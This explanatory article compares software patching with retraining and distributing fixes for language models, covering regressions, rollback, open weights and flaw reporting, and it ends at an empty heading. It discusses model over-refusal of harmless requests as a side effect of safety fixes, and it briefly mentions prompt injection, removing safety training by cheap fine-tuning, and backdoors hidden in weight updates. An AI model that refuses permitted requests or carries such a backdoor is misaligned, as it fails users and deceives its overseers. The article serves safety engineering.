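# Patching language models after release: retraining against harmful outputs, and how it compares with fixing software

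## How software is patched, and what can be patched in a language model

A patch is a change to a released system, meant to fix a known fault and leave the rest as it was. Software companies and volunteer projects regularly issue patches, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to make similar fixes. A released model may give a user instructions for making a poison, go along with a delusion, or obey a command that somebody has hidden in a web page. The developer then has to stop this happening again without making the model worse for everyone else.

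One proposal is for language model developers to copy the routine for patching open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. They would take a reported failure, generate many variants of it, retrain the model against them, check the result and release an update. Whether this can work depends partly on why the routine works for software and how often it fails there.

### One bug, from report to release

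In early December 2025, the volunteers who maintain the programming language Python released version 3.14.1. According to Python's announcement (2025), it contained around 558 bug fixes, build improvements and documentation changes. The release also introduced an error in a feature called the dataclass, which lets a programmer list the data that a kind of object should hold and then generates the function that sets up each new object. If a programmer had switched that function off and turned on a memory-saving option named "slots", a program that ran before the update now produced an error. Programmers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work.

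The report became issue 142214 on Python's public bug tracker. Under the rules in *Lifecycle of a pull request*, part of the project's guide for contributors, whoever reviews a fix first reproduces the bug to confirm that it exists and that the reported steps trigger it. A three-line class definition was enough to reproduce this bug.

Next, a programmer has to find the faulty line. Here, it fetched a piece of information attached to the set-up function without checking that the information existed. When the function was switched off, there was none, so the program stopped. Jelle Zijlstra wrote the patch, *Fix two regressions in dataclasses* (2025), for CPython, the standard version of Python. The new line checks for the information, and the program continues if there is none. The patch also fixed a second, rarer regression in the same file. It added 50 lines and deleted four. Of the added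 lines, ten are in the dataclass code, 12 describe the changes for users, and 28 make up two new tests. One test builds a class with both options set, stores the number 10 in it and checks that 10 comes back.

Before anyone accepts such a patch, the contributor has to run all of Python's tests, old and new, because the change may interfere with a part of the system that its author never thought about. Maintainers reject fixes without tests and ask contributors to address one issue at a time. A second person reads the change, applies it, tries to trigger the bug again and looks for related cases that the author missed. Maintainers add an accepted fix to the main line of development first, then to older versions. The fix for issue 142214 reached users in version 3.14.2, which van Kemenade announced three days after 3.14.1 (*Python 3.14.2 and 3.13.11 are now available!*, 2025).

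Companies whose software updates itself on customers' machines often take the further precaution of releasing updates in stages. The *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* describes a typical arrangement at CrowdStrike, which sells a security program that runs on its customers' computers. New versions go to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and a cautious customer can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

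Three days is fast, and the reasons are ordinary. Zijlstra could point to the line at fault. Nobody had to argue about the correct behaviour, because the same program had run without an error one version earlier. The new test gives the same result whenever anyone runs it. The change was also short enough for a reviewer to read and understand in full.

Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, used AI models to analyse the public history of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The median security fix changes seven lines, and the median is no higher for bugs that had been in the code for years than for recent ones. Small fixes were also followed by fewer further fixes. Fixes of one or two lines were followed by an average of 0.023 further fixes within two years, while fixes of 81 to 160 lines were followed by 0.351, about fifteen times as many.

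### How often software patches fail

Python 3.14.1 was a maintenance release, so the dataclass bug is an example of a repair that did damage. Another regression in the same release affected programs that were running while somebody upgraded Python. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to test, and Python's developers do not test upgrades of this kind, according to the changelog, which the Linux distributor openSUSE reproduces.

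In 2011, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* by Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes to released versions of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs had the highest error rate, at 39%. These bugs appear only when two tasks run in a particular order, so a test can pass many times before it fails. Unfamiliarity with the code also played a part, as 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved.

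The newer figures are lower. Across some 71,000 kernel fixes from 2018 to 2023, Beale found about 7.6 follow-up fixes per hundred within two years. The rate did not improve over the period. This is a minimum, because it counts a follow-up only if its author named the earlier fix. So the two studies don't contradict each other, and neither supports the idea that a software patch normally fixes a problem for good.

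A patch can leave part of the fault in place or break something else. Li and Paxson's 2017 study of more than 4,000 security fixes, cited by Beale, found that about 7% were incomplete and about 5% broke something. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined 1,646 vulnerabilities for which the US national database lists more than one patch. Many had multiple patches for harmless reasons, such as separate patches for separate versions. But in 641 cases an earlier patch had been incomplete, and in 119 it had introduced a new bug.

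One of their examples of an incomplete fix is in XFS, a Linux file system that read a count from the disk without checking its size. The first patch rejected any count above a maximum, which stopped the attack its author had in mind but missed a variation on it. The code stored the count as a signed integer, which can be negative, so a large enough value from the disk became negative and passed the check. The complete fix arrived 18 days later and consisted of one word, "unsigned".

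The volume of fixes adds to the strain. The number of fixes to kernel code more than six months old tripled between mid-2025 and mid-2026, apparently because people had begun using AI tools to look for old flaws. Over the same year, the share of those fixes with a recorded test fell from 11.8% to 6.9%. It is too early to tell whether the new fixes are worse. So far they have had fewer quick follow-ups than usual. Beale thinks this may mean that they are better or easier fixes, or only that everyone is busy with older code.

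The most expensive failure on record came from an update that skipped the usual staged release. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but not the small files of detection rules that it sent out between versions, which it classed as configuration data rather than code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because in all twelve automated test cases, and in the first rules that CrowdStrike released, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.

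On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the 21st value. The company had also written its checking software for 21 values, so the file passed. On customers' machines the program tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had gone down, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Ten days later the company reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Its remedies were mostly ordinary precautions that it had not applied to this kind of file: checking that the two counts match, testing every field with something other than a wildcard, and releasing files in stages.

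Patching somebody else's software can also cause trouble. In November 2026, the US National Security Agency's internal network suffered three days of disruption. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed this to systems that failed to restart after patches to the programming language PHP (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

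### How a language model is made and served

A language model is, in effect, one enormous formula. It takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does. The weights start out random and are then set by training rather than written by hand.

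The first and largest stage of training uses a huge collection of text. The training software shows the model a passage, looks at the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and turns this into a penalty, the loss L, which is high when that probability was low. It then works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This quantity is the gradient, ∂L/∂w, and every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

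w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After a great many repetitions, the model is good at continuing text, and has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning because these help with prediction. It is not yet a good assistant, and may well continue a question with more questions.

Everything after this stage is post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, called the reward signal, and training shifts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from people, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Much of a chatbot's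 manner, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, comes from post-training. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

To serve the model, the developer loads one checkpoint onto many machines. The weights then stay fixed while people use it. When a user sends a message, the software combines the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer that the user normally doesn't see) with the conversation so far, in that order. The model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many services also run a guard classifier, a separate model that labels the user's message or the answer as allowed or blocked.

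A language model has no counterpart to the faulty line in the dataclass code. It computes a harmful answer token by token using billions of weights, many of which it also uses to explain a tax form or correct a poem. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that a programmer can fix a bug directly in the source code, but a language model's developers don't know which weights to adjust.

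Training can change the weights without anyone knowing what each one does, because the gradient gives a direction for changing all of them. But it is hard to make the right amount of change. Mitchell's example was a model that had finished training before Rishi Sunak became British prime minister. If the correction is too weak, the model gives Sunak's name only in reply to one particular wording. If it is too strong, the model may also name Sunak when somebody asks for the prime minister of India. The weak correction resembles the first XFS patch, which also fixed only the immediate case. Another programmer could read that patch and see the mistake, but the difference between two checkpoints is a list of billions of small numerical changes, and the practical way to find out their effect is to question the new model.

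The other conditions for a quick repair are also weaker for language models. The correct behaviour was clear for the dataclass bug, but the right response to a question about the lethal dose of a painkiller depends on who is asking and why. A model trained to refuse such questions will also refuse nurses who have a legitimate reason to ask. Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, is a common side effect of safety fixes. Tests are also less repeatable. The software picks tokens partly at random, so a model's fault, like a concurrency bug, may appear in some runs and not others. A fault that occurs in one answer in a thousand will usually be missed in a hundred test runs.

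A fault in a model can still have a cause that people can find. The weights are hard to read, but people chose the training data and designed the reward signal, and they can inspect both. A reward signal that rewards flattery is an identifiable cause in much the same sense as a faulty line of code. But it lies in the process that produced the weights, so correcting it has no effect on the checkpoint already in use until somebody trains again.

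### Where a fix can go

A developer can therefore intervene in several places to deal with a harmful output. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude for a model the developer runs on its own machines.

| Place | What the developer does | Speed | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Adds or rewrites an instruction | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that carries the prompt, though the model may not follow it | Easy: restore the old text |
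| Guard classifier | Adds a rule, or trains the classifier on the new failure | Hours to days | Whatever the classifier recognises, including some harmless text that looks similar; the model itself stays the same | Easy: return to the old classifier |
| Fine-tuned weights | Trains the current checkpoint further on examples of the right behaviour | Days to weeks | Other wordings of the same request, if the lesson carries over; possibly unrelated behaviour too | Easy while the old checkpoint is at hand; hard once later training builds on the new one |
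| Training data or reward signal for the next model | Corrects the source of the fault and trains again | Weeks to months | The whole fault, if the developer has found the real cause | Poor: going back means another round of training |
| Rollback | Withdraws an update and serves the previous version again | Minutes to a day or so | Everything the update changed, good and bad; no help with a fault that the older version shares | Easy: release the update again |

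The quick options don't change the model's underlying tendency. A user's message can override an instruction in the system prompt, and a classifier can only block what it recognises. These options are still worth using, and software developers also make quick fixes when they are in a hurry. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Chamilo, a program for running online courses, that let attackers upload dangerous files. The developers first closed off direct access to the upload folder, and 16 days later released a proper fix that filtered the files themselves. Blocking a harmful output immediately and retraining the model some weeks later would follow the same pattern, as long as the retraining is actually done.

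A change to the system prompt can be dangerous if it goes to every user at once after light checks, even though it looks harmless because it is a few words of plain English and anyone can reverse it. CrowdStrike's rule file was also small and was not code. It was dangerous because the company sent it to every customer at once, after lighter checks than a new version of the program would have had.

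Software's clearest advantage over language models is in rollback, because its developers can remove one component and keep the rest of an update. Python 3.14 came with a new garbage collector, the part of the system that frees memory a program no longer needs. After users reported that it put heavy pressure on memory, the maintainers restored the old one in version 3.14.5, which also included around 154 other fixes and improvements (Python release notes, 2026). A model's developer can ordinarily restore only a whole checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. If an update made the model better at mathematics but worse at handling users in distress, rolling it back would also remove the improvement in mathematics.

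All of this applies to a model that people use through the developer's own service. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They can publish a corrected checkpoint too, but they can't make anyone use it, and whoever runs the model controls the system prompt and the classifier.

### Five steps for comparing repairs

Repairs to models differ a good deal in method, and it is easier to compare them step by step: report, vary, repair, verify, ship.

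A report brings a failure to the developer's attention, ideally with enough detail to reproduce it. For a language model, that means the exact prompt, the model version, the answer and roughly how often the model gives it. The time taken to fix the failure is counted from when it was reported.

Varying a failure means writing new prompts that test the same fault in other words or circumstances. The closest equivalent in software is fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of random or altered inputs and checks for crashes. This step matters more for a model than it did for the dataclass code, because a developer can learn little from a single prompt about how far a fault extends. The developer trains the model on some of the variants and should use the others, called held-out variants, only to test whether the fix extends beyond the training examples.

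The repair is the change itself, in one or more of the places in the table.

A patch to a language model, like a patch to software, can fail to fix the fault or can break something else, so the developer has to check for both. Testing the model on variants of the reported prompt that were left out of the retraining shows whether the patch fixed the fault or only the reported example. The developer also has to test the model's other behavior, including whether it now refuses harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. A fall in the number of harmful answers doesn't show that the rest of the model still works, because a model that refused every request would give no harmful answers.

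A developer can ship a repaired model in almost the same way as patched software. The developer can release it to a small share of users first, watch what happens, tell people what changed, and keep the previous checkpoint ready to serve.

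## The proposal to maintain models like open-source software

In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2023, machine learning researcher Colin Raffel proposed that people maintain language models the way volunteers maintain Python. He complained that released models are "never updated". People use a model as it is until a better one comes along. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, had tens of millions of downloads, but there was no effective way to update it.

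Raffel compared this with a Python frozen at its first release, which would lack sets, Unicode, true-or-false values and thousands of bug fixes contributed by volunteers. He wanted a large community to improve models in the same way, partly to correct bias and other bad behaviour and partly to give more people a say in them. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 was estimated to have cost millions of dollars, so a few rich organisations made most of the decisions. He was writing about pretrained models, which are general-purpose models that other people fine-tune, but a safety fix to a chatbot has to meet much the same requirements.

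### What a community would need

A programmer who fixes a bug in Python sends the other maintainers only the lines that changed, which for the dataclass patch meant 54 lines. Ordinary training changes every weight at every step, so a contributor who trains a model for even an hour has to send the whole model. Raffel listed several ways to avoid this. A contributor can train only a small module added to the original model, or change only a few chosen weights. Some models consist of many submodels and use only a few of them for each input, so a contributor could replace one submodel and keep the rest.

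A community also has to combine changes that people make at the same time. Git, the program most programmers use to track changes, does this automatically when two people have edited different parts of a file. If they have edited the same lines, a person has to decide which changes to keep. When two people each train a copy of a model, they usually change all the same weights, so nearly everything conflicts. The standard solution is to average the two copies' weights, but this can make the model worse when the copies have learned from different kinds of data. In a community they usually would, because one contributor might be working on Swahili and another on chemistry.

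The maintainers also need tests. Python's tests run automatically, and each one passes or fails. The natural way to test a pretrained model is to fine-tune it for each task people use it for, typically dozens, and measure the results. A project with 30 tasks and 100 proposed changes a month would need 3,000 training runs a month to test them all. Raffel suggested reusing earlier fine-tuning, or working with models that can do many tasks without fine-tuning. Today's chatbots are models of that kind, so testing has become easier since he wrote. Deciding what counts as a pass is still hard, because nobody has a full specification of what a model should do.

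Many software projects use semantic versioning, a numbering system that lets users know what to expect from an update. A patch release, such as a change from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2, contains only bug fixes. A minor release, such as 2.5.0, adds features but leaves old programs working, while a major release, such as 3.0.0, may break them. Under Raffel's proposal for models, a patch release would change only the values of weights, perhaps a small share of them, and would guarantee no significant loss of performance on the tasks the model supports. A minor release could alter the model's structure but would keep most of its weights. A major release could replace everything.

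The guarantee is the difficult part. Python 3.14.1 was a bug-fix release, but it broke the dataclass. A model's maintainers would have to list the supported tasks, decide how large a loss is significant, and measure every task before each release. The guarantee would not cover anything missing from the list. If the list included translation but not refusing requests for poison recipes, maintainers could release a patch that improved translation but ruined the model's ability to refuse those requests.

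### Git-Theta: commits and merges for weights

Raffel and eight colleagues built a tool for the first two requirements, small updates and merging. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2023) describes the tool, an extension to Git that tracks changes inside a checkpoint. Developers usually store models in Git with another extension, Git LFS, which treats the checkpoint as one opaque file and stores the whole file again even if only one weight changes. Git-Theta instead divides the checkpoint into "parameter groups", each typically one table of weights.

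Suppose a model has three groups of weights, A, B and C, and a contributor retrains only B. When the contributor records the new version (a "commit"), Git-Theta computes a fingerprint of each group and compares it with the stored one. A and C match, so Git-Theta keeps references to the old copies. For B, it stores the new values or, if shorter, a description of the change, such as the positions and new values of the few weights that changed. Anyone who retrieves the new model gets the old A and C with the updated B.

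Suppose somebody else has also changed B on a separate branch of the project. When the two branches merge, Git-Theta detects the conflict and lets the user keep either version, go back to the version both started from, or take the average. If a weight in B started at 0.50 and is now 0.54 on one branch and 0.48 on the other, the average is 0.51, which keeps half of each change. If the rise to 0.54 was part of a safety fix, somebody has to test whether the fix still works after averaging, particularly when the other branch has moved the weight in the opposite direction.

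Kandpal and colleagues tried the system on T0 3B, a language model with about three billion weights, making six commits. They added the original model, then trained it on a small reasoning dataset with a method that produces compact updates. Next, they created two branches, retrained all the weights on a different new dataset on each, and merged the branches by averaging. Finally, they deleted some vocabulary entries the model no longer needed.

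Git LFS stored 11.4 GB for every commit. Git-Theta needed 0.27 GB for the compact update and almost nothing for the deletion. The three commits that changed all the weights still took between 10.4 and 10.6 GB each, with savings only from compression. Git-Theta used 41.5 GB in total, 27% less than the 57.0 GB the paper gives for Git LFS. However, six Git LFS commits of 11.4 GB add up to 68.4 GB, which would make the saving 39%. Git-Theta was also slower, taking nearly eight minutes to record the compact update, compared with under two and a half for Git LFS.

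So the savings are large only if contributors stick to compact updates. The merge went well, and the combined model did better than before on one of the two datasets. But all three datasets test much the same skill, judging whether one statement follows from another, so this was an easy case for averaging. The experiment did not involve a safety fix. The tool also lists which groups of weights differ between two versions, but it doesn't show how those differences affect the model's answers.

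### What people do with open models

Raffel's "never" was too strong, at least by 2024. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) studied models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, and used an AI model to sort about 235,000 commits by type. The most common types concerned the training set-up, output data and descriptive information about the project. The study also covered more than 1,200 formal releases from 127 models with at least five releases each. Of those releases, 1,044 involved documentation.

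In a comparison of weight details between releases of 27 models, the most common change was to the values of the weights, while their structure stayed the same. A patch release would look like this, but so would retraining for any other reason, and the comparison can't show whether a fault went away.

Most models get few updates after release. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The median time between commits was 27 minutes and the mean was 52.6 days. This probably means that most people upload a model, correct a few things in the same sitting and leave it, while a minority come back months later.

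Version numbers for language models are unreliable. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. For 40.87% of the changes to weight files, neither the version name nor the documentation reflected the change. Major versions contained more changes than minor ones, an average of 31 against 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that model owners often choose the numbers arbitrarily. A user who sees version 1.1 replace version 1.0 can't tell from the number whether it is safe to switch.

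A fix may also fail to reach the file that people download. Many open models have their training code on GitHub and their finished weights on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared the dates of changes on the two sites for 325 families of models. In the most common pattern, which covered 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites hardly overlapped, and often work stopped on one site while it continued on the other. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face, whereas Python's users had a fix for the dataclass bug in three days. Because the researchers matched the dates of changes rather than their content, they regard their figures as a minimum.

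The closest equivalents to Raffel's patch release have come from companies. In September 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus, after users reported that V3.1 mixed Chinese with English and sometimes produced stray characters. On the model page, DeepSeek describes an update that "maintains the model's original capabilities" while fixing these problems, and lists scores on 12 benchmarks, of which nine rose and three fell. Among those three, the rating on Codeforces, a test of competitive programming, fell from 2091 to 2046, and the score on a Chinese web-search test fell from 49.2 to 45.0.

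Some of this may be noise, but it is hard to tell because DeepSeek also changed the model's coding and search abilities in the same release. Python's maintainers, by contrast, ask that each change address one issue. The table has no score for language mixing, the fault users had complained about. DeepSeek also notes on the page that some of the weights are in the wrong number format, and leaves the correction to a future release.

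The French company Mistral made a similar repair to Mistral Small 3.1, which sometimes repeated itself endlessly. In a description reproduced in Red Hat AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, Mistral calls version 3.2 a "minor update" that should match or slightly improve on the old model in everything else. This is close to Raffel's guarantee, but it is an expectation rather than a promise. According to Featherless' *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506 Overview*, endless or repetitive answers fell from 2.11% to 1.29% on an internal measure, which is still more than half the earlier rate.

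### Hosted models and downloaded copies

DeepSeek (2025) announced that Terminus was available in its app, on its website and through its API, the connection that customers' programs use, and that anyone could download the weights. DeepSeek's change log shows that both model names in use on the API moved to Terminus on the same date, so customers whose programs used either name got the fix without doing anything. To get the fix, anyone who had already downloaded V3.1 had to hear about the update, download the new weights and redo any changes of their own.

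Automatic updates bring customers repairs, but they can also break a product that depends on the old behaviour. A week after Terminus, DeepSeek moved the same two names to another version. Some developers instead let customers keep using one dated version, which is called pinning. Customers who pin a version avoid new regressions but also miss new repairs, like CrowdStrike customers who stay a version behind. The developer also decides how long the old version remains available. In December 2025, DeepSeek offered one variant at a separate address that included its expiry date, two weeks away.

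*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers set their own conditions for accepting an update. A company that uses a model to write code might require more than 95% of database functions to pass their tests, all structured output to be valid, and no security violations. It would check each condition separately, so that a better overall score could not hide a failure in one of them. This works best for customers who can pin the old version, since otherwise the new version is already running when the tests fail.

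In a small trial with 25 prompts, Chishti and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect that Anthropic, the model's developer, changed something without announcing it, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain the difference. Anthropic's own account, which they cite, is better evidence that a model's performance can change after release. It describes faults in August 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Pinning a model's weights therefore does not guarantee consistent results, because a fault in the system that serves the model can still make its output worse.

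Downloading a model is the most secure way to pin a version, because the weights stay the same until the user changes them, but it also means that nobody can withdraw a bad version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model, which deters casual users, but copies elsewhere remain in use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI could restore the previous version. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, which are downloaded more than three million times a month.

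Fixes are even harder to get to derivatives, the models that people make by altering somebody else's. The 52,227 models in the 2024 study by Ajibode and colleagues came from only 299 base models, but patching those 299 would not fix the models derived from them, because a derivative does not inherit a fix to its base. Suppose a base model has weights W, and somebody fine-tunes it, adding a change D, and publishes W + D. If the original developer later makes a patch P, the base becomes W + P, but the derivative is still W + D.

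A program that uses a Python library gets the library's fixes when its owner upgrades the library. A derivative contains its own altered copy of the base, so somebody has to either add the patch to it, giving W + D + P, or repeat the fine-tuning on the patched base. Either way, they have to test the result, because D may undo what P repaired. Raffel hoped research would let people carry old fine-tuning over to an updated base, which would make these updates easy.

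Even a compressed copy, which does the same job in less memory, has to be made again for each version. For popular models, someone usually does this quickly. When Mistral Small 3.2 came out, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, couldn't find a hosted version to try, but a volunteer had already posted a compressed copy he could download. An obscure derivative of the older version may never be remade for the new one.

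Safety testing doesn't carry over to derivatives either. Anyone can remove a model's safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, according to research that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews, and fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken it by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) therefore assigns patching to whoever deploys the derivative. The deployer applies a patch made for all models descended from the same base, without retraining, and then decides whether to release or block the model. The tests used fixed lists of prompts and no jailbreaks optimised against the patched model, so they provide little evidence of how well the patch would resist a determined attacker.

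Another approach is to distribute a filter and leave the weights unchanged. The makers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, expect people to ask for the removal of personal information that it may have learned. Its use policy, quoted in the forum thread *Apertus*, promises a regularly issued file of hashes, which are fingerprints computed from pieces of text. Users can check the model's output against the file and remove whatever matches. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* advises them to download the latest file every six months, but adds that there is no filter yet. Once there is one, it will protect people only where users install it, and a software company that relied on customers to check a web page twice a year would not expect many of them to be up to date.

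### Cost and misuse

Community maintenance would be most useful for faults that the original developer has little reason to fix, such as bad answers in a language with few paying customers. Kandpal and colleagues counted more than 10,000 variants of BERT on Hugging Face and asked what people could do if they could combine all that training. Open weights also help outsiders find faults. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. With a working system for contributions, people who found a fault could also repair it.

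The first objection is cost. Git-Theta makes it cheaper to store and send a change, but the main expense is probably the machines that train and test each proposal and the people who judge the results. Fixing an old model also brings little reward when a new one is about to replace it. Terminus, for example, lasted a week on DeepSeek's own service.

Misuse is a more serious worry. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and a tool that makes safety fixes easy to share also makes it easy to share changes that remove safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* acknowledges that publishing the material behind its patch carries a similar risk. A malicious contributor could also hide a backdoor in an update, making the model behave badly only when it receives a particular phrase. Nobody can read a change to millions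 of weights as they would 54 lines of Python, so a reviewer would find the backdoor only by happening to test the right phrase.

Most of the misuse objection, though, is an objection to publishing weights at all. Once the weights are public, an attacker can strip out the safeguards whether or not a community maintains the model. Leaving it unmaintained does not hinder the attacker, and it leaves honest users with the known faults. Accepting contributions does create the backdoor problem, however, so a project would need to limit whose updates it takes.

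Developers who publish a model's weights can't recall them, so they have more reason to deal with faults before release. They can release the model to a small group first, or remove harmful material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that models trained without such material resist malicious fine-tuning ten times as well as models with defences added after training. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering the data works for whole fields of knowledge, such as the biology behind dangerous pathogens, but much less well for general tendencies, such as toxicity or whether the model refuses harmful requests. Many of the faults that developers patch after release are general tendencies, so filtering would not have prevented them.

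## Reporting a flaw so that the developer fixes it

Many faults in a model appear only when millions of people are using it, so the person who notices one often doesn't work for the developer. Software companies have had decades to develop procedures for outsiders to report faults. AI companies have copied some of these procedures, mainly for the parts of their products that are ordinary software.

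### How researchers report a software vulnerability

The dataclass bug went onto Python's public tracker. That would be a bad way to report a security flaw, because attackers read the tracker too. A researcher who finds a way to steal passwords from a program normally tells its maker in private and agrees to keep quiet for a limited time while the company prepares a fix, after which both publish. This is called coordinated disclosure. The time limit matters because a company that could keep a flaw secret forever would have little reason to hurry.

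The flaw also gets a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that lets researchers, companies and customers know they are talking about the same problem. Approved companies assign numbers for their own products. OpenAI (2025) is one of them, and its policy follows the usual order. The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, often reserves a CVE number once it has confirmed the flaw and begun work on it, and later publishes an advisory, crediting the researcher on request. But the policy sets no deadline, and OpenAI discusses a publication date only once it has a fix or an adequate workaround.

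A finished record is short. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, republishes a record of a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. The flaw allowed prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The record lists the affected versions, so a customer running version 17.6.4 can see that the fix is in 17.6.5. It also credits the person who reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults.

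When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988. It normally publishes the flaw 45 days after first trying to reach the companies, whether or not they have a fix.

### A standard report for AI flaws

In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarised the paper's argument in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, writing that many researchers who find a flaw tell nobody, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre thought that people either email a flaw to the developer and never hear of it again, or post it on social media to shame the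 company, and that neither ensures a repair.

The proposal covers more than security. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) pointed out that many reports of bias don't fit this definition, and suggested the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope.

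Longpre and Appel want researchers to report flaws on a standard form and developers to protect those who do so in good faith. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, so a researcher who sends a model the same question 200 times to measure a fault may break them. Under a "safe harbour", the developer would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke its published rules. But a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a poison sends much the same prompts as someone who wants to poison people. Clear rules help, but a developer would still have to decide some cases on little evidence.

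### One report, filled in

Suppose a hardware shop uses a company's model to answer customers' questions, and the model tells a customer to mix bleach with an acidic limescale remover, which gives off chlorine gas. The imagined report below gives the kinds of information Longpre and Appel ask for and spells out the details needed to repeat the test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The dated version of 14 October 2026, with extended reasoning off |
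| Access | The developer's API, from Britain, on 20 November 2026 |
| System prompt | "You help customers of a hardware shop. Keep answers short." |
| Exact input | "My shower has mould and limescale. How do I get rid of both in one go?" |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 300 tokens |
| Fault | The answer recommends using bleach and an acidic descaler together |
| Failure rate | 6 of 200 runs, each in a new conversation |
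| Policy violated | The developer's rule against dangerous practical advice |
| Tags | Physical injury; no malicious user needed |

Temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token. The system prompt may also matter. If the fault disappears when the researcher deletes "Keep answers short" from it, the model may have learned about the danger but omitted the warning for brevity.

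The report includes a failure rate, which a software bug report would seldom need. Six failures in 200 runs is a rate of 3%. At that rate, an engineer who tries the prompt 20 times has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing no failure, and might reasonably close the report as impossible to reproduce. The engineer would need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even the 3% is uncertain, since six failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

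The same figure also helps to test the repair. If the rate were still 3%, a run of 200 answers without a failure would happen only about once in 440 attempts. A clean run would therefore be good evidence of an improvement on this wording, although the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

An ordinary customer on a chatbot's website could fill in much less of the form, because the site normally hides the system prompt and sampling settings. But developers' own forms often don't ask for what a customer does know. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers that they need the model, version, access route and location, because Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and also runs inside other companies' products. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest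 to an open text box.

Even the right model name may not identify the system that produced the fault, because a developer can reassign the name to a new model, as DeepSeek did after Terminus, or change the system prompt or a filter behind it. So when an engineer can't reproduce a fault, it may be gone, it may now need slightly different wording to trigger it, or it may by chance not have appeared. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness but not always all of it, because the way servers group requests can change the rounding in their calculations.

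### One flaw in several companies' models

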